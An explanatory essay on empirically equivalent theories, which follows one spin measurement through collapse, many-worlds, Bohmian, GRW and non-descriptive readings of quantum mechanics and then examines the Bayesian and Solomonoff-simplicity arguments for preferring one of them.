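# Choosing Between Theories That Make the Same Predictions: The Case of Quantum Mechanics

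## Rival theories that predict the same

Scientists normally settle a dispute between two theories by testing a case where their predictions differ. Sometimes no such case exists, and the evidence does not settle which of several incompatible theories is true. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms, light and small particles, is the best-known unresolved example. Physicists agree on how to calculate what an experiment will show, but they disagree about what the calculation describes. On one account, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. On another, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. The question of whether anything other than experiment could favour one such account applies to theories in general, and Newton's physics gives a simpler case.

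### One set of laws, any number of speeds

Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which a body is either truly at rest or truly moving, and he took the universe as a whole to be at rest in it. Suppose instead that the whole universe drifts through absolute space at 100 kilometres per second in some fixed direction. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this pair of theories famous in *The Scientific Image* (1980), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* treats it as the classic illustration of the problem. (Van Fraassen's own wording, which Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, quotes, concerns the centre of gravity of the solar system. The reasoning is the same.)

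Under Newton's laws, no observation could reveal the drift. His second law connects the force on a body to its acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. His law of gravitation makes the force between two bodies depend on their masses and the distance between them. Adding the same constant velocity to everything changes none of these distances, so it changes no forces. It also changes no accelerations, because each velocity still changes at the same rate. The laws therefore predict the same orbits, tides and eclipses. Newton said that bodies in a given space move among themselves in the same way whether the space is at rest or moving uniformly in a straight line. Each possible speed and direction of drift gives a different theory, so there are infinitely many, and at most one is true.

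Two theories are empirically equivalent if they give the same predictions for every possible observation. If they agree only on the observations that people can make now, they are equivalent in practice, and a new observation can end that equivalence. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) gives the example of Newton's particle theory of light and Christiaan Huygens's wave theory. Both could explain refraction and several other optical effects, and the tie lasted until an experiment found a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory predicts.

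Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers should treat every claim of equivalence as provisional. Instruments improve, so people can observe more. Theories also yield predictions only when combined with other assumptions, which change too. With an added assumption about light, even absolute rest was once open to test. Nineteenth-century physicists who took light to be a wave in a stationary ether expected optical experiments to show the earth's speed through it. That result would have given "absolute rest" a meaning that Newton's laws alone could not, but the experiments detected no such speed. A defender of underdetermination can accept all this and reply that a theory remains underdetermined if it always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes.

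A better reason to be unimpressed by the Newtonian example is that the rivals differ so little. Acuña calls absolute velocity a superfluous hypothesis, since it plays no part in deriving any prediction, and points out that physicists know how to remove it. In neo-Newtonian space-time, a structure from the early twentieth century, it makes no sense to ask whether a place now is the same place as one an hour ago. Absolute velocity is therefore undefined, though acceleration is still defined, and the infinitely many theories become a single theory. The philosopher John Earman similarly complained in 1993 that all the variants agree about what exists.

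Earman offered a harder case instead. In one theory, gravity is a force acting in flat space-time. In another, there is no gravitational force, and bodies fall freely through curved space-time. Both theories predict the same orbits. They disagree about whether gravitational force exists, and removing an unneeded number will not settle that. The rival versions of quantum mechanics resemble this case more than the first, since they differ over what exists and some also differ over the basic laws.

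### Two problems under one name

Underdetermination covers two situations that philosophers have often conflated, partly because the same two men made both famous. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing in the early twentieth century, described the holist form. He observed that nobody ever tests a hypothesis by itself, because getting a prediction also requires assumptions about instruments, background conditions and other laws. When the prediction fails, the scientist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

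The orbits of Uranus and Mercury illustrate the difficulty. In the early nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, Urbain Leverrier, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, proposed another unknown planet in 1859. He called it Vulcan and placed it close to the sun, but nobody could confirm it. This time the fault lay in Newton's theory, which general relativity replaced. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone that the two cases differed. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, and held that a person can keep any belief by changing enough others. Laudan replied that the fact that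 people can do this doesn't show that it would be reasonable.

The other form, which philosophers call contrastive, concerns predictions that succeed. Several theories fit a body of evidence equally well, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer one of them. Duhem made this point too, arguing that even if an experiment refuted the particle theory of light beyond all doubt, it would not prove the wave theory, because light might be neither. He asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" In a familiar comparison, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many.

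The contrastive form is the one at issue in quantum mechanics. The rival theories exist side by side, are complete enough to use, and agree with the experiments done so far. They did not arise from patching a theory after a failed prediction.

Quantum mechanics is a more serious example than most because rival theories that make the same predictions are otherwise either rare or too easy to construct. One recipe is to take any theory and claim that everything it predicts about observable things is true but the theory itself is false. André Kukla, who defended such recipes in the 1990s, also suggested a world that obeys the theory when somebody is looking and behaves differently when nobody is. Rivals of this sort exist for every belief, including the belief that there is a table in the room, so they raise no special difficulty for science. Philip Kitcher spoke for most philosophers when he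 asked the sceptic to produce an actual rival explanation before expecting anyone to lose confidence. Tulodziecki notes that a recipe guarantees a rival for every theory but threatens science no more than it threatens common sense, while rivals that scientists take seriously threaten only the theories that have them, as quantum mechanics does.

### Why realists need theoretical virtues

Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. The best-known argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that on any other philosophy the success of science would be a miracle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, the reasoning is that our best theories predict with astonishing accuracy, which is to be expected if they are roughly true but would be an extraordinary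 coincidence if they were far from the truth. Realists conclude that these theories are probably roughly true.

Empirically equivalent rivals weaken this argument at the step from success to truth. If two incompatible theories make the same predictions, both are equally successful and at least one is false, so success cannot distinguish a true theory from a false one. How much this weakens the argument depends on how much the rivals differ. Someone who believes the universe is at rest, when in fact it drifts, is still right about gravity, mass and the planets, so their theory can be called roughly true. Someone who believes in a single world with hidden particle positions, when in fact there are vast numbers of branching worlds, has made a much larger mistake, which "roughly true" does not comfortably cover.

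Tulodziecki sets out the case against realism as two premises. The first is that every theory has empirically equivalent rivals, and the second is that only fit with the evidence bears on whether to believe a theory. Realists can dispute the first premise for science in general, but that reply doesn't help where physicists already have such rivals. There, realists have to attack the second premise, usually by appealing to theoretical virtues, which are good features of a theory other than its fit to the data.

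Lists of virtues vary. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, named five criteria in 1977: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, distinguishes twelve. One of them is accuracy itself, and the other eleven are these:

- Simplicity: the theory assumes less than its rivals do to account for the same facts.
- Unification: it covers more kinds of fact without assuming more.
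- Explanatory depth: it can answer more questions about what would have happened had conditions been different.
- Causal adequacy: the causes it names could plausibly produce the effects.
- Internal consistency: no part of it contradicts another.
- Internal coherence: its parts belong together, with no patch added just to remove one difficulty.
- Universal coherence: it sits well with the rest of what people have good reason to believe.
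- Beauty: people who understand it properly take pleasure in it.
- Durability: it has survived tests.
- Fruitfulness: it has led to further discoveries.
- Applicability: people have used it to build or control things.

People who write about quantum mechanics often add clarity, meaning that a theory states exactly what exists and what laws govern it.

Not all of these criteria can help us choose between equivalent rivals. Such theories are equally accurate by definition, and almost equally durable, because any test that one survives the other would survive too. They may differ in applicability and fruitfulness, but often only because scientists happened to work with one theory first. The choice therefore depends mainly on simplicity, unification, explanatory depth, the forms of coherence, and clarity, which concern how a theory is built and what it explains.

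Both sides agree that scientists use these virtues when they choose theories. Realists hold that a theory with the virtues is more likely to be true, while van Fraassen holds that they are reasons to use a theory but not to believe it.

### The problem in terms of odds

Critics of Putnam's argument say that even if few false theories are successful, one cannot infer that a successful theory is probably true without knowing how common true theories were to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on realism illustrates this with a medical test that never misses a disease but gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, then among a thousand people the test finds the one who is ill and wrongly flags about a hundred who are not. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, not the 90 per cent that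 the test's error rate might suggest.

What a person needs in both cases is a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in. The other ingredient is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Bayes' rule combines them, and for two rival theories A and B and some data D, physicists and philosophers often write it as a comparison, as in Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, a set of course notes for physicists:

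P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This follows from writing Bayes' rule for each theory and dividing one equation by the other. The overall probability of the data, usually the hard part to estimate, appears in both equations and cancels.

The data affect the choice between A and B only through the last fraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if their likelihoods differ for some possible outcome of some possible observation. If A and B are empirically equivalent, there is no such outcome, so the two likelihoods are equal and the fraction is 1 whatever anyone observes.

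Suppose a physicist thinks theory A more probable than theory B at odds of 1024 to 1. Both theories say that a detector will click on the left with probability one half and on the right with probability one half. It clicks on the left. The likelihood ratio is one half over one half, which is 1, so the odds stay at 1024 to 1. After a million clicks, both theories give the exact sequence the same tiny probability, so the odds are still unchanged. A colleague who began at 1024 to 1 in favour of B also stays there, and no amount of data like this will bring the two closer to agreement.

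A third theory, C, predicts that the detector always clicks on the left. If the physicist again starts with odds of 1024 to 1 for A against C, each left click halves those odds, because it is twice as probable on C as on A. Ten left clicks in a row bring the odds to even, and twenty make them 1024 to 1 in favour of C. A single right click rules out C. A strong prior opinion therefore delays agreement by only a small number of observations when theories make different predictions, but it alone determines the odds when their predictions are the same.

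Data can still raise the probabilities of A and B together, at the expense of other theories. Suppose A starts with a probability of 10.24 per cent, B with 0.01 per cent and all other theories with the rest. If experiments rule out the others, A rises to about 99.9 per cent and B to about 0.1 per cent. The experiments support the statement "A or B", but the split between the two comes entirely from the prior. The 99.9 per cent also assumes that there is no further theory that nobody has thought of. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that there usually is one. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, and later for Descartes's and Newton's, also supported successors that nobody had yet conceived.

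Laudan and Leplin argued that two hypotheses can entail the same observations and still have unequal support, because one of them belongs to a wider theory that has succeeded elsewhere. Their example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. By their account, atomic theory does not entail Brownian motion, yet Brownian motion supported atomic theory through statistical mechanics, the wider programme to which atomic theory belonged. In the odds form, such support would have to enter through either the likelihood ratio or the prior odds. If the link to a wider theory makes some possible observation more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, then the likelihood ratio for that observation is not 1, and the two hypotheses were never equivalent in the sense used here. Otherwise, the link affects only the prior odds, and one can ask whether it should.

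Any reason for preferring one of two equivalent theories is therefore a reason about priors. A doctor can get the prior for a disease by counting patients, but nobody has an independent way to find out what share of theories are true, so a physicist who starts at 1024 to 1 needs another kind of justification. Formal accounts of simplicity try to supply one, and even a number. The positions on quantum mechanics differ on whether, when two incompatible theories give the same probability to every possible observation, any feature of the theories themselves makes one more likely to be true, and if so, which feature and by how much. One can answer that simplicity does, that clarity does, or that nothing does and the odds should be left unset. One can also reject the question for quantum mechanics, on the ground that the theory was never a description of the world, so its supposed rivals have nothing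 to be incompatible about.

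## Quantum mechanics and its rival versions

Quantum mechanics represents a physical system by a wave function, a mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. Physicists developed the theory in the 1920s, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, no data have ever contradicted it. The rival versions disagree about what happens during a measurement. Following one simple measurement through each version shows where they differ and how they still reach the same prediction.

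### A spin of 0.8 up and 0.6 down

Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach first performed the measurement in 1922. They sent silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, which pushes each atom up or down according to its spin, a kind of built-in angular momentum. The beam split in two. It would have spread into a continuous smear if spin could point at any angle, like the axis of an ordinary top. Physicists call an atom in the upper beam spin up and one in the lower beam spin down.

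An atom can also enter the magnet in a superposition, which is a combination of the two spin states. Suppose a physicist prepares atoms in the state

0.8 (up) + 0.6 (down).

The two numbers are amplitudes. The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, gives the probability of a result as the squared magnitude of its amplitude. The rule uses the magnitude because amplitudes can be negative or complex. Since 0.8² is 0.64 and 0.6² is 0.36, about 64 per cent of the atoms will go up and 36 per cent will go down.

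A second experiment counts against the idea that 64 per cent of the atoms were up all along and the physicist merely didn't know which. If the physicist turns the magnet about 74 degrees from the vertical, towards the correct side, quantum mechanics predicts that every atom in this state will go towards the magnet's new "up". An atom that is definitely up has an amplitude of 0.8 for that result, and an atom that is definitely down has an amplitude of 0.6. In the superposition, each of these is multiplied by the state's own amplitude for up (0.8) or down (0.6), and the products are added before squaring: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, which gives a probability of 1² = 1. In a mixed beam of 64 per cent up atoms and 36 per cent down atoms, the probability would be 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54 per cent. Physicists call the adding of amplitudes interference, and they use it to tell a superposition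 from a mixture.

### How the superposition reaches the observer

The wave function changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ,

where ψ is the wave function, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H represents the energy of the system, including the effect of any forces. The equation involves no chance. It is also linear, which means that if it turns state A into A′ and state B into B′, it turns any combination of A and B into the same combination of A′ and B′.

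Measuring devices consist of atoms, so it seems that the equation should apply to them too. Imagine a device with a pointer that starts at "ready". If the device works, an up atom sends the pointer to the "up" mark, and a down atom sends it to the "down" mark. Linearity then settles what happens to the superposition:

[0.8 (up) + 0.6 (down)] (ready) → 0.8 (up)(pointer at "up") + 0.6 (down)(pointer at "down").

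The atom and the pointer are now entangled, meaning that the wave function describes them jointly and gives neither a state of its own. An observer who looks at the pointer also consists of atoms, and the same reasoning gives

0.8 (up)(pointer at "up")(observer sees "up") + 0.6 (down)(pointer at "down")(observer sees "down").

The equation doesn't remove either part or identify one as the real one. Yet everyone who does the experiment sees the pointer at a single mark, and this conflict is called the measurement problem.

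The example is idealised, because real devices make errors, disturb the atom and interact with their surroundings. The difficulty remains, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories*. Angelo Bassi and Gian Carlo Ghirardi proved in 2000 that the same kind of superposition arises even if the device sometimes fails, destroys the atom or starts out entangled with the rest of the universe. They assumed only that physicists can prepare the atom in a superposition, that the device is reasonably reliable and that linear laws govern everything.

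The philosopher Tim Maudlin stated the problem in 1995 as three claims that cannot all be true, which Egg and Saatsi (2021), in *Scientific realism and underdetermination in quantum theory*, use to sort the rival theories:

- The wave function specifies all the physical properties of a system.
- The wave function always follows a linear equation such as Schrödinger's.
- Measurements have definite results, so the device ends up indicating up or down and not both.

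In Bohmian mechanics, the wave function is only part of the description, because particles also have definite positions. In collapse theories, the wave function does not always follow the Schrödinger equation. In many-worlds, a measurement has more than one result.

### Decoherence

Physicists sometimes suggest that a process called decoherence solves the problem without any of these changes. Air molecules and light constantly strike the pointer and scatter differently depending on where it stands. This entangles them with the pointer, and each of the two parts of the superposition soon includes its own arrangement of molecules and light.

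This changes the result of the experiment with the tilted magnet. The contribution 0.8 × 0.8 now goes with one state of the pointer and its surroundings, and 0.6 × 0.6 goes with another. If the physicist tests the atom alone, the physicist must therefore square the two contributions before adding them, so the probability falls from 1 to 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54 per cent, the same as for a mixture. Interference still exists in the atom, pointer and surroundings taken together, but detecting it would require controlling all the molecules and light involved. This loss of detectable interference through interaction with the surroundings is called decoherence.

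Decoherence happens very quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003) gives the example of a dust speck with a radius of 10⁻⁷ metres floating in air. Within a nanosecond, interference disappears between positions about 10⁻¹⁴ metres apart, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus. Large size does not guarantee decoherence, however. Physicists have shielded some superconducting devices well enough to observe superpositions of different large-scale currents.

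Decoherence explains why nobody sees a pointer interfering with itself, but it doesn't explain why anyone sees a single result. The surroundings have joined the superposition, which still has two parts with amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6. If anything, decoherence widens the problem, since the air and light around every object constantly produce such superpositions, even when nobody is measuring. All the rival versions accept decoherence, because it follows from the Schrödinger equation, and most of them rely on it.

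### Textbook collapse

Textbooks deal with the measurement problem by adding a rule. The wave function follows the Schrödinger equation except during a measurement, when it jumps at random to one of the possible results, with the probability that the Born rule gives. In the example it becomes (up)(pointer at "up") in 64 per cent of cases and (down)(pointer at "down") in 36 per cent. The jump also explains why a second measurement along the same direction gives the same result as the first.

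This recipe assumes the 64/36 split instead of deriving it. Lewis, in an essay also titled *Collapse Theories*, objects to the appeal to measurement but accepts collapse itself. We have no good reason to think that measurements start a special kind of physical process, and the textbook rule does not define which interactions count as measurements. One physicist may apply the rule when the atom reaches the device, and another when the observer looks. Both get 64 and 36 per cent because the amplitudes stay the same along the chain from atom to observer, so ordinary experiments don't reveal where the collapse occurs. John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner placed it between the physical world and the observer's consciousness. The physicist John Bell complained that the division was "shifty", since a defender could always move it.

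### Many-worlds

Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the wave function describes the whole world, observers included, and always follows the Schrödinger equation. Physicists call this form of quantum mechanics, with no collapse and nothing added, unitary quantum mechanics. On Everett's approach, both parts of the final superposition in the example exist. In one part, the atom went up and the observer sees "up", and in the other, the atom went down and the observer sees "down". Each part is called a branch, and each observer sees one definite result because the observer belongs to only one branch.

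Decoherence determines what counts as a branch. One can split a wave function into parts in many ways, just as one can split a journey into north and east or into another pair of directions. Critics once objected that many-worlds needed an extra rule to determine which split gives the worlds. Simon Saunders and David Wallace, who have led the modern defence of the theory, reply that only some parts remain stable and stop affecting one another, and that decoherence picks these out. On their view a world is a pattern in the wave function, much as a table is a pattern of atoms, so worlds are not among the theory's basic ingredients. Wallace also accepts that there is no exact number of branches, because decoherence is a matter of degree.

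A many-worlds physicist obtains 64/36 by giving each branch a weight equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. The weights add up to 1, and when a branch splits again its successors share its weight, so the weights follow the arithmetic of probability. If the physicist measures a hundred atoms, the branches contain every possible sequence of ups and downs, including a hundred ups in a row. Branches with between 54 and 74 ups together carry about 97 per cent of the weight, and with more atoms the weight concentrates more closely around 64 per cent ups. An observer who treats weight as probability will therefore expect the results that laboratories find. Philosophers dispute whether this treatment follows from the theory or needs a further assumption, given that every result occurs.

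### Bohmian mechanics

In Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie discovered in 1927 and David Bohm rediscovered in 1952, the wave function also always follows the Schrödinger equation. The theory adds particles that have definite positions at all times, and a second law by which the wave function guides them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics* gives this law, the guidance equation, as

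dQₖ/dt = (ħ/mₖ) Im(ψ*∂ₖψ / ψ*ψ).

The left-hand side is the velocity of particle k, which has position Qₖ and mass mₖ. On the right, ψ* is the complex conjugate of ψ, ∂ₖ gives the rate at which ψ changes with that particle's coordinates, and Im takes the imaginary part. The right-hand side is evaluated at the actual positions of all the particles, so one particle's velocity can depend on where distant particles are at the same instant, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

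The right-hand side is also the flow of the Born-rule probability divided by its density, so the particles move with that flow. If their positions follow the distribution |ψ|² at one time, they therefore follow it at all later times. Bohmians also assume that the positions start out with this distribution, which they call quantum equilibrium by analogy with thermal equilibrium in a gas. They still debate whether this assumption is an independent postulate or can be justified from the dynamics.

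Norsen (2013), in *The Pilot-Wave Perspective on Spin*, analysed the magnet experiment with a model simple enough to solve without a computer. He uses probabilities of two thirds and one third, but the same steps work for 64% and 36%. The model treats the silver atom as a single particle guided by a wave packet of uniform strength with sharp top and bottom edges. The magnet gives the up part of the wave an upward speed v and the down part a downward speed v. While the two parts overlap, the particle moves at their weighted average, 0.64v − 0.36v = 0.28v upwards. The overlap ends when each part has travelled half the packet's width. By then the particle has risen 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 packet widths, unless it has already left the overlap.

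A particle that starts 0.14 widths below the centre reaches the last point of overlap. Particles that start higher end up in the upper beam, and those that start lower end up in the lower beam. The higher region covers 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64 of the packet. The packet has uniform strength, so in quantum equilibrium the particle is equally likely to start anywhere in it and goes up with probability 64 per cent. The pointer then moves to "up" or "down" accordingly, since it too consists of particles with positions. The part of the wave function that belongs to the other result still exists, but decoherence keeps it from affecting the particles, so physicists can ignore it from then on.

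The particle's starting position and the apparatus together decide the result. David Albert pointed out in 1992 that a magnet with the same shape but reversed polarity also measures vertical spin, but often gives a different answer for the same starting position. In the example, the reversed magnet sends the stronger, up part of the wave downwards. An atom that starts in the top 36 per cent of the packet counts as up with the first magnet and down with the second. One that starts in the bottom 36 per cent counts as down with the first and up with the second, and one in the middle 28 per cent counts as up with both. Each magnet still gives 64 per cent up. On this account, a spin measurement does not reveal a spin value that the atom already had.

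Quantum equilibrium prevents a physicist from predicting the result by finding out whether an atom starts above or below the critical line. If a detector shows that the atom is in the upper half of the packet, the interaction with the detector leaves an effective wave function that covers only that half. This narrower packet has its own critical line, 36 per cent of the way up from its lower edge, so the odds are still 64 to 36. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì gave the general argument in 1992. If the joint distribution of a particle and everything outside it is |ψ|², then the distribution of the particle's position, given the exact state of everything outside, is the squared magnitude of the wave function that remains for the particle. Every instrument reading and every memory is outside the particle, so no record can locate it more precisely than that wave function allows,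 and its exact trajectory remains hidden. If the positions did not start in quantum equilibrium, the theory would give different frequencies. For example, if every atom started in the top tenth of the packet, they would all go up.

### Spontaneous collapse

In 1986 Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a collapse that needs no measurement. In their theory, which physicists call GRW, the wave function is a complete description of a system, but random localisations interrupt the Schrödinger equation. Three rules define them:

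- Each particle undergoes localisations at random times, independently of the others, at an average rate of f = 10⁻¹⁶ per second.
- A localisation of a particle at point x multiplies the wave function by a bell curve proportional to exp[−(q − x)²/2d²], where q is the particle's coordinate and d is about 10⁻⁷ metres.
- The probability that the localisation happens at x is the squared size of the wave function after that multiplication, so it is most likely where the Born rule would make the particle most likely to turn up.

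A single particle undergoes a localisation on average once every 1/f, or 10¹⁶ seconds, which is roughly 320 million years. Encyclopedias often round this to a hundred million. A silver atom has about 155 protons, neutrons and electrons, so one of them would undergo a localisation about every two million years, and the atom will almost certainly pass through the magnet undisturbed. Even when a localisation occurs, it hardly affects the inside of an atom, because the bell curve is about a thousand times wider than the atom.

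A pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes 10²³ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁷ localisations per second, or one every ten-millionth of a second. A single localisation is enough to move the whole pointer to one mark. The superposition has two parts, one with all the pointer's particles near "up" and the other with all of them near "down". If the marks are a centimetre apart and one particle localises near "up", the bell curve leaves the first part almost unchanged and multiplies the second by about exp(−5 × 10⁹), a decimal with more than two billion zeros after the point. The second part includes every other particle's "down" position too, so these all become negligible together. By the third rule, the localisation happens near "up" with probability 0.64 and near "down" with probability 0.36.

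Decoherence usually happens long before a localisation. The dust speck in air loses interference within a nanosecond, but GRW would take some weeks to localise it because it contains only a few billion protons and neutrons. In such cases the localisation removes all but one of the branches that decoherence has already separated.

The bell curve never reaches zero, so a trace of the other result always remains. Some philosophers ask whether the measurement then has only one result. Ghirardi answered that the wave function determines how matter is spread through ordinary space, where the trace amounts to a negligible density. Bell suggested instead that the world consists of the localisation events themselves, which he described as flashes. GRW also fails for systems of identical particles. Ghirardi, Rimini and Philip Pearle fixed this in a successor called CSL (continuous spontaneous localisation),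 which replaces the sudden jumps with a continuous random process.

### Readings on which the wave function does not describe the world

The measurement problem assumes that the superposition of pointer positions represents the pointer. Several positions reject that assumption, the oldest being the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s. Bohr held that people can describe the world only in classical terms, such as waves or particles moving through space, and that the quantum world does not fit those terms. On his view, quantum mechanics is therefore a tool for calculating the probabilities of an apparatus's readings from a classical description of the apparatus. In the example, 0.8 and 0.6 are used to calculate the probabilities of 64 and 36 per cent, but do not describe anything in the atom.

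The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to Bohr's reading of quantum mechanics. Physicists explain interference by waves that combine, and Bohr's reading loses this explanation because it denies that the waves are real. It also needs a boundary between the classical apparatus and the quantum atom, although the apparatus is made of atoms.

Christopher Fuchs, David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack defend QBism, the view that a wave function expresses one person's expectations about the results of their own actions. A physicist who assigns amplitudes of 0.8 to "up" and 0.6 to "down" is 64 per cent confident of seeing "up". When "up" appears, the physicist adopts a new wave function, and collapse is just this change in expectations. The philosopher Richard Healey argues that a pragmatist reading resolves the measurement problem. He too regards the wave function as a guide to belief,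 but he holds that the right one depends on a person's physical situation, so 64 per cent is the objectively correct degree of confidence for anyone in the physicist's position. Acuña, in *Charting the landscape of interpretation, theory rivalry, and underdetermination in quantum mechanics* (2021), rejects the charge that such views treat physics as a mere instrument for prediction, since their holders think that quantum mechanics reflects something about the world.

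Such readings face a challenge from a theorem that Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published in 2012. Egg and Saatsi call it a powerful result against the idea that the wave function represents knowledge of a system's physical state, but add that it doesn't rule out every such reading.

In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, introduced in 1996, a system has properties only relative to other systems with which it has interacted. Relative to the pointer in the example, the atom is up or down. Relative to a colleague outside the sealed laboratory, the atom and pointer are still in the superposition, and the colleague expects to find "up" with probability 64 per cent on opening the door. Rovelli holds that both accounts are correct and that every account is relative to some system.

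### One set of equations or several

Many-worlds, the non-descriptive readings and relational quantum mechanics all use the same mathematics. Acuña notes that Bohr and Everett added no new equations to the standard formalism but disagreed about what it means. Acuña still counts their readings as rival theories, because each adds its own philosophical postulates. Other versions also differ in their physical laws. Collapse theories alter the Schrödinger equation, while Bohmian mechanics keeps it and adds particles and a guidance equation.

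The Born rule also plays a different part in each approach. Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, explains that unitary quantum mechanics applies it to any measurable quantity, once decoherence has produced a lasting record. Bohmian mechanics applies it only to positions, which is enough because every measurement ends with something in a particular place, such as a pointer at a mark. In a collapse theory the probabilities come directly from the random law of motion. Wallace argues that Bohmian mechanics and collapse theories work only for a limited part of physics, though he accepts that all three approaches succeed for a measurement like this one.

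Each version gives a probability of 0.64 that an atom lands up, so for every atom that does, the likelihood ratio between any two versions is 1. Collapse theories would differ from the others only in a much harder experiment, in which a physicist performed the tilted test on the atom, pointer and surroundings as a single system. If the Schrödinger equation holds without exception, as in many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, the two contributions add and the result is certain. If a GRW localisation has already removed one part, the probability of that result is 54 per cent. Collapse theories are therefore equivalent to the others at most in practice, while many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics in quantum equilibrium give the same probabilities even for this test.

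## The case that simplicity picks out many-worlds

If two theories give the same probability to every observation, no observation can change the odds between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that many-worlds should start with better odds than quantum mechanics with collapse. In *Decoherence is Simple*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he claims that simpler theories deserve higher prior probabilities, that simplicity can be measured mathematically, and that many-worlds is the simpler of the two. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, also prefers many-worlds to every rival, but he rejects assigning probabilities to theories at all.

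### Simplicity as a number of bits

Occam's razor, the principle of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Yudkowsky objects that this doesn't give a numerical measure of simplicity, and that the obvious measure, counting words, fails. The novelist Robert Heinlein joked that the simplest explanation for anything is that a neighbour is a witch and she did it. This explanation is short only because "witch" is a short word for a complicated idea and because it leaves out what she did.

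One can measure how complicated a hypothesis is by writing it as a computer program that outputs its predictions and counting the program's length in bits. Suppose a rock rolling down a hill has travelled one metre after one second and nine metres after three. A program that outputs these positions will need a routine that squares the time, and adding a routine that simulates a witch would only make it longer. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program for a given output its Kolmogorov complexity.

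Another approach is to imagine sending the data to a friend in the shortest possible message. Mentioning a witch doesn't shorten the message, because the friend still needs every distance. Stating Galileo's law, that the distance grows with the square of the time, lets the sender leave out thousands of measurements. Statisticians call this minimum message length. According to Yudkowsky, the two approaches are provably equivalent in their most developed forms.

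A scheme called Solomonoff induction turns lengths into probabilities. A program of L bits gets the prior

2⁻ᴸ,

so each extra bit halves it. A theory whose program is ten bits longer than its rival's starts at odds of 1 to 1024. The prior has to shrink with length somehow, because the number of possible strings of bits doubles with each added bit, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The formula keeps to that limit if no valid program is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, for example, and their priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1.

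Evidence can overcome this handicap if the two theories make different predictions. If they make the same ones, it is permanent.

### Why the number of worlds does not count

The most common objection to many-worlds is that it violates Occam's razor by adding a vast number of worlds that nobody can observe. Yudkowsky answers that the formula counts the bits in a program, not the memory it uses or how long it runs. A many-worlds program contains only the Schrödinger equation and a starting state, and the worlds appear as it runs. Chemists believe, on a finite amount of evidence, that a gram of hydrogen contains about six hundred billion trillion atoms. Yudkowsky asks how much evidence it would take to believe in that many separate laws.

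He treats code and memory differently because each bit of a program could have had the other value, so a longer program shares a total probability of 1 with more alternatives. Using more memory creates no such alternatives. Heavy memory use also isn't peculiar to many-worlds, since simulating a wave function takes an enormous amount of memory in any version of quantum mechanics.

A lottery shows what does lower a theory's probability. A friend who has bought one of a million tickets claims that "I will win tomorrow" is a simpler hypothesis than "someone will win tomorrow", because it mentions one person and one ticket instead of a million. The claim is wrong. "Someone will win" is true whichever ticket wins, so its probability is the sum over all the tickets, while the friend's hypothesis gets only one ticket's share. Yudkowsky concludes that the rule "count laws, not objects" is slightly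 inaccurate, because a theory loses probability for whatever it has to specify individually, whether a law or the position of a particular billiard ball. If the friend goes on to win ten lotteries in a row, the hypothesis that the friend always wins becomes credible despite its low initial probability. Singling out one person in a million lowers a hypothesis's probability by a factor of about a million, or 20 bits, and the first win alone is enough evidence to offset that.

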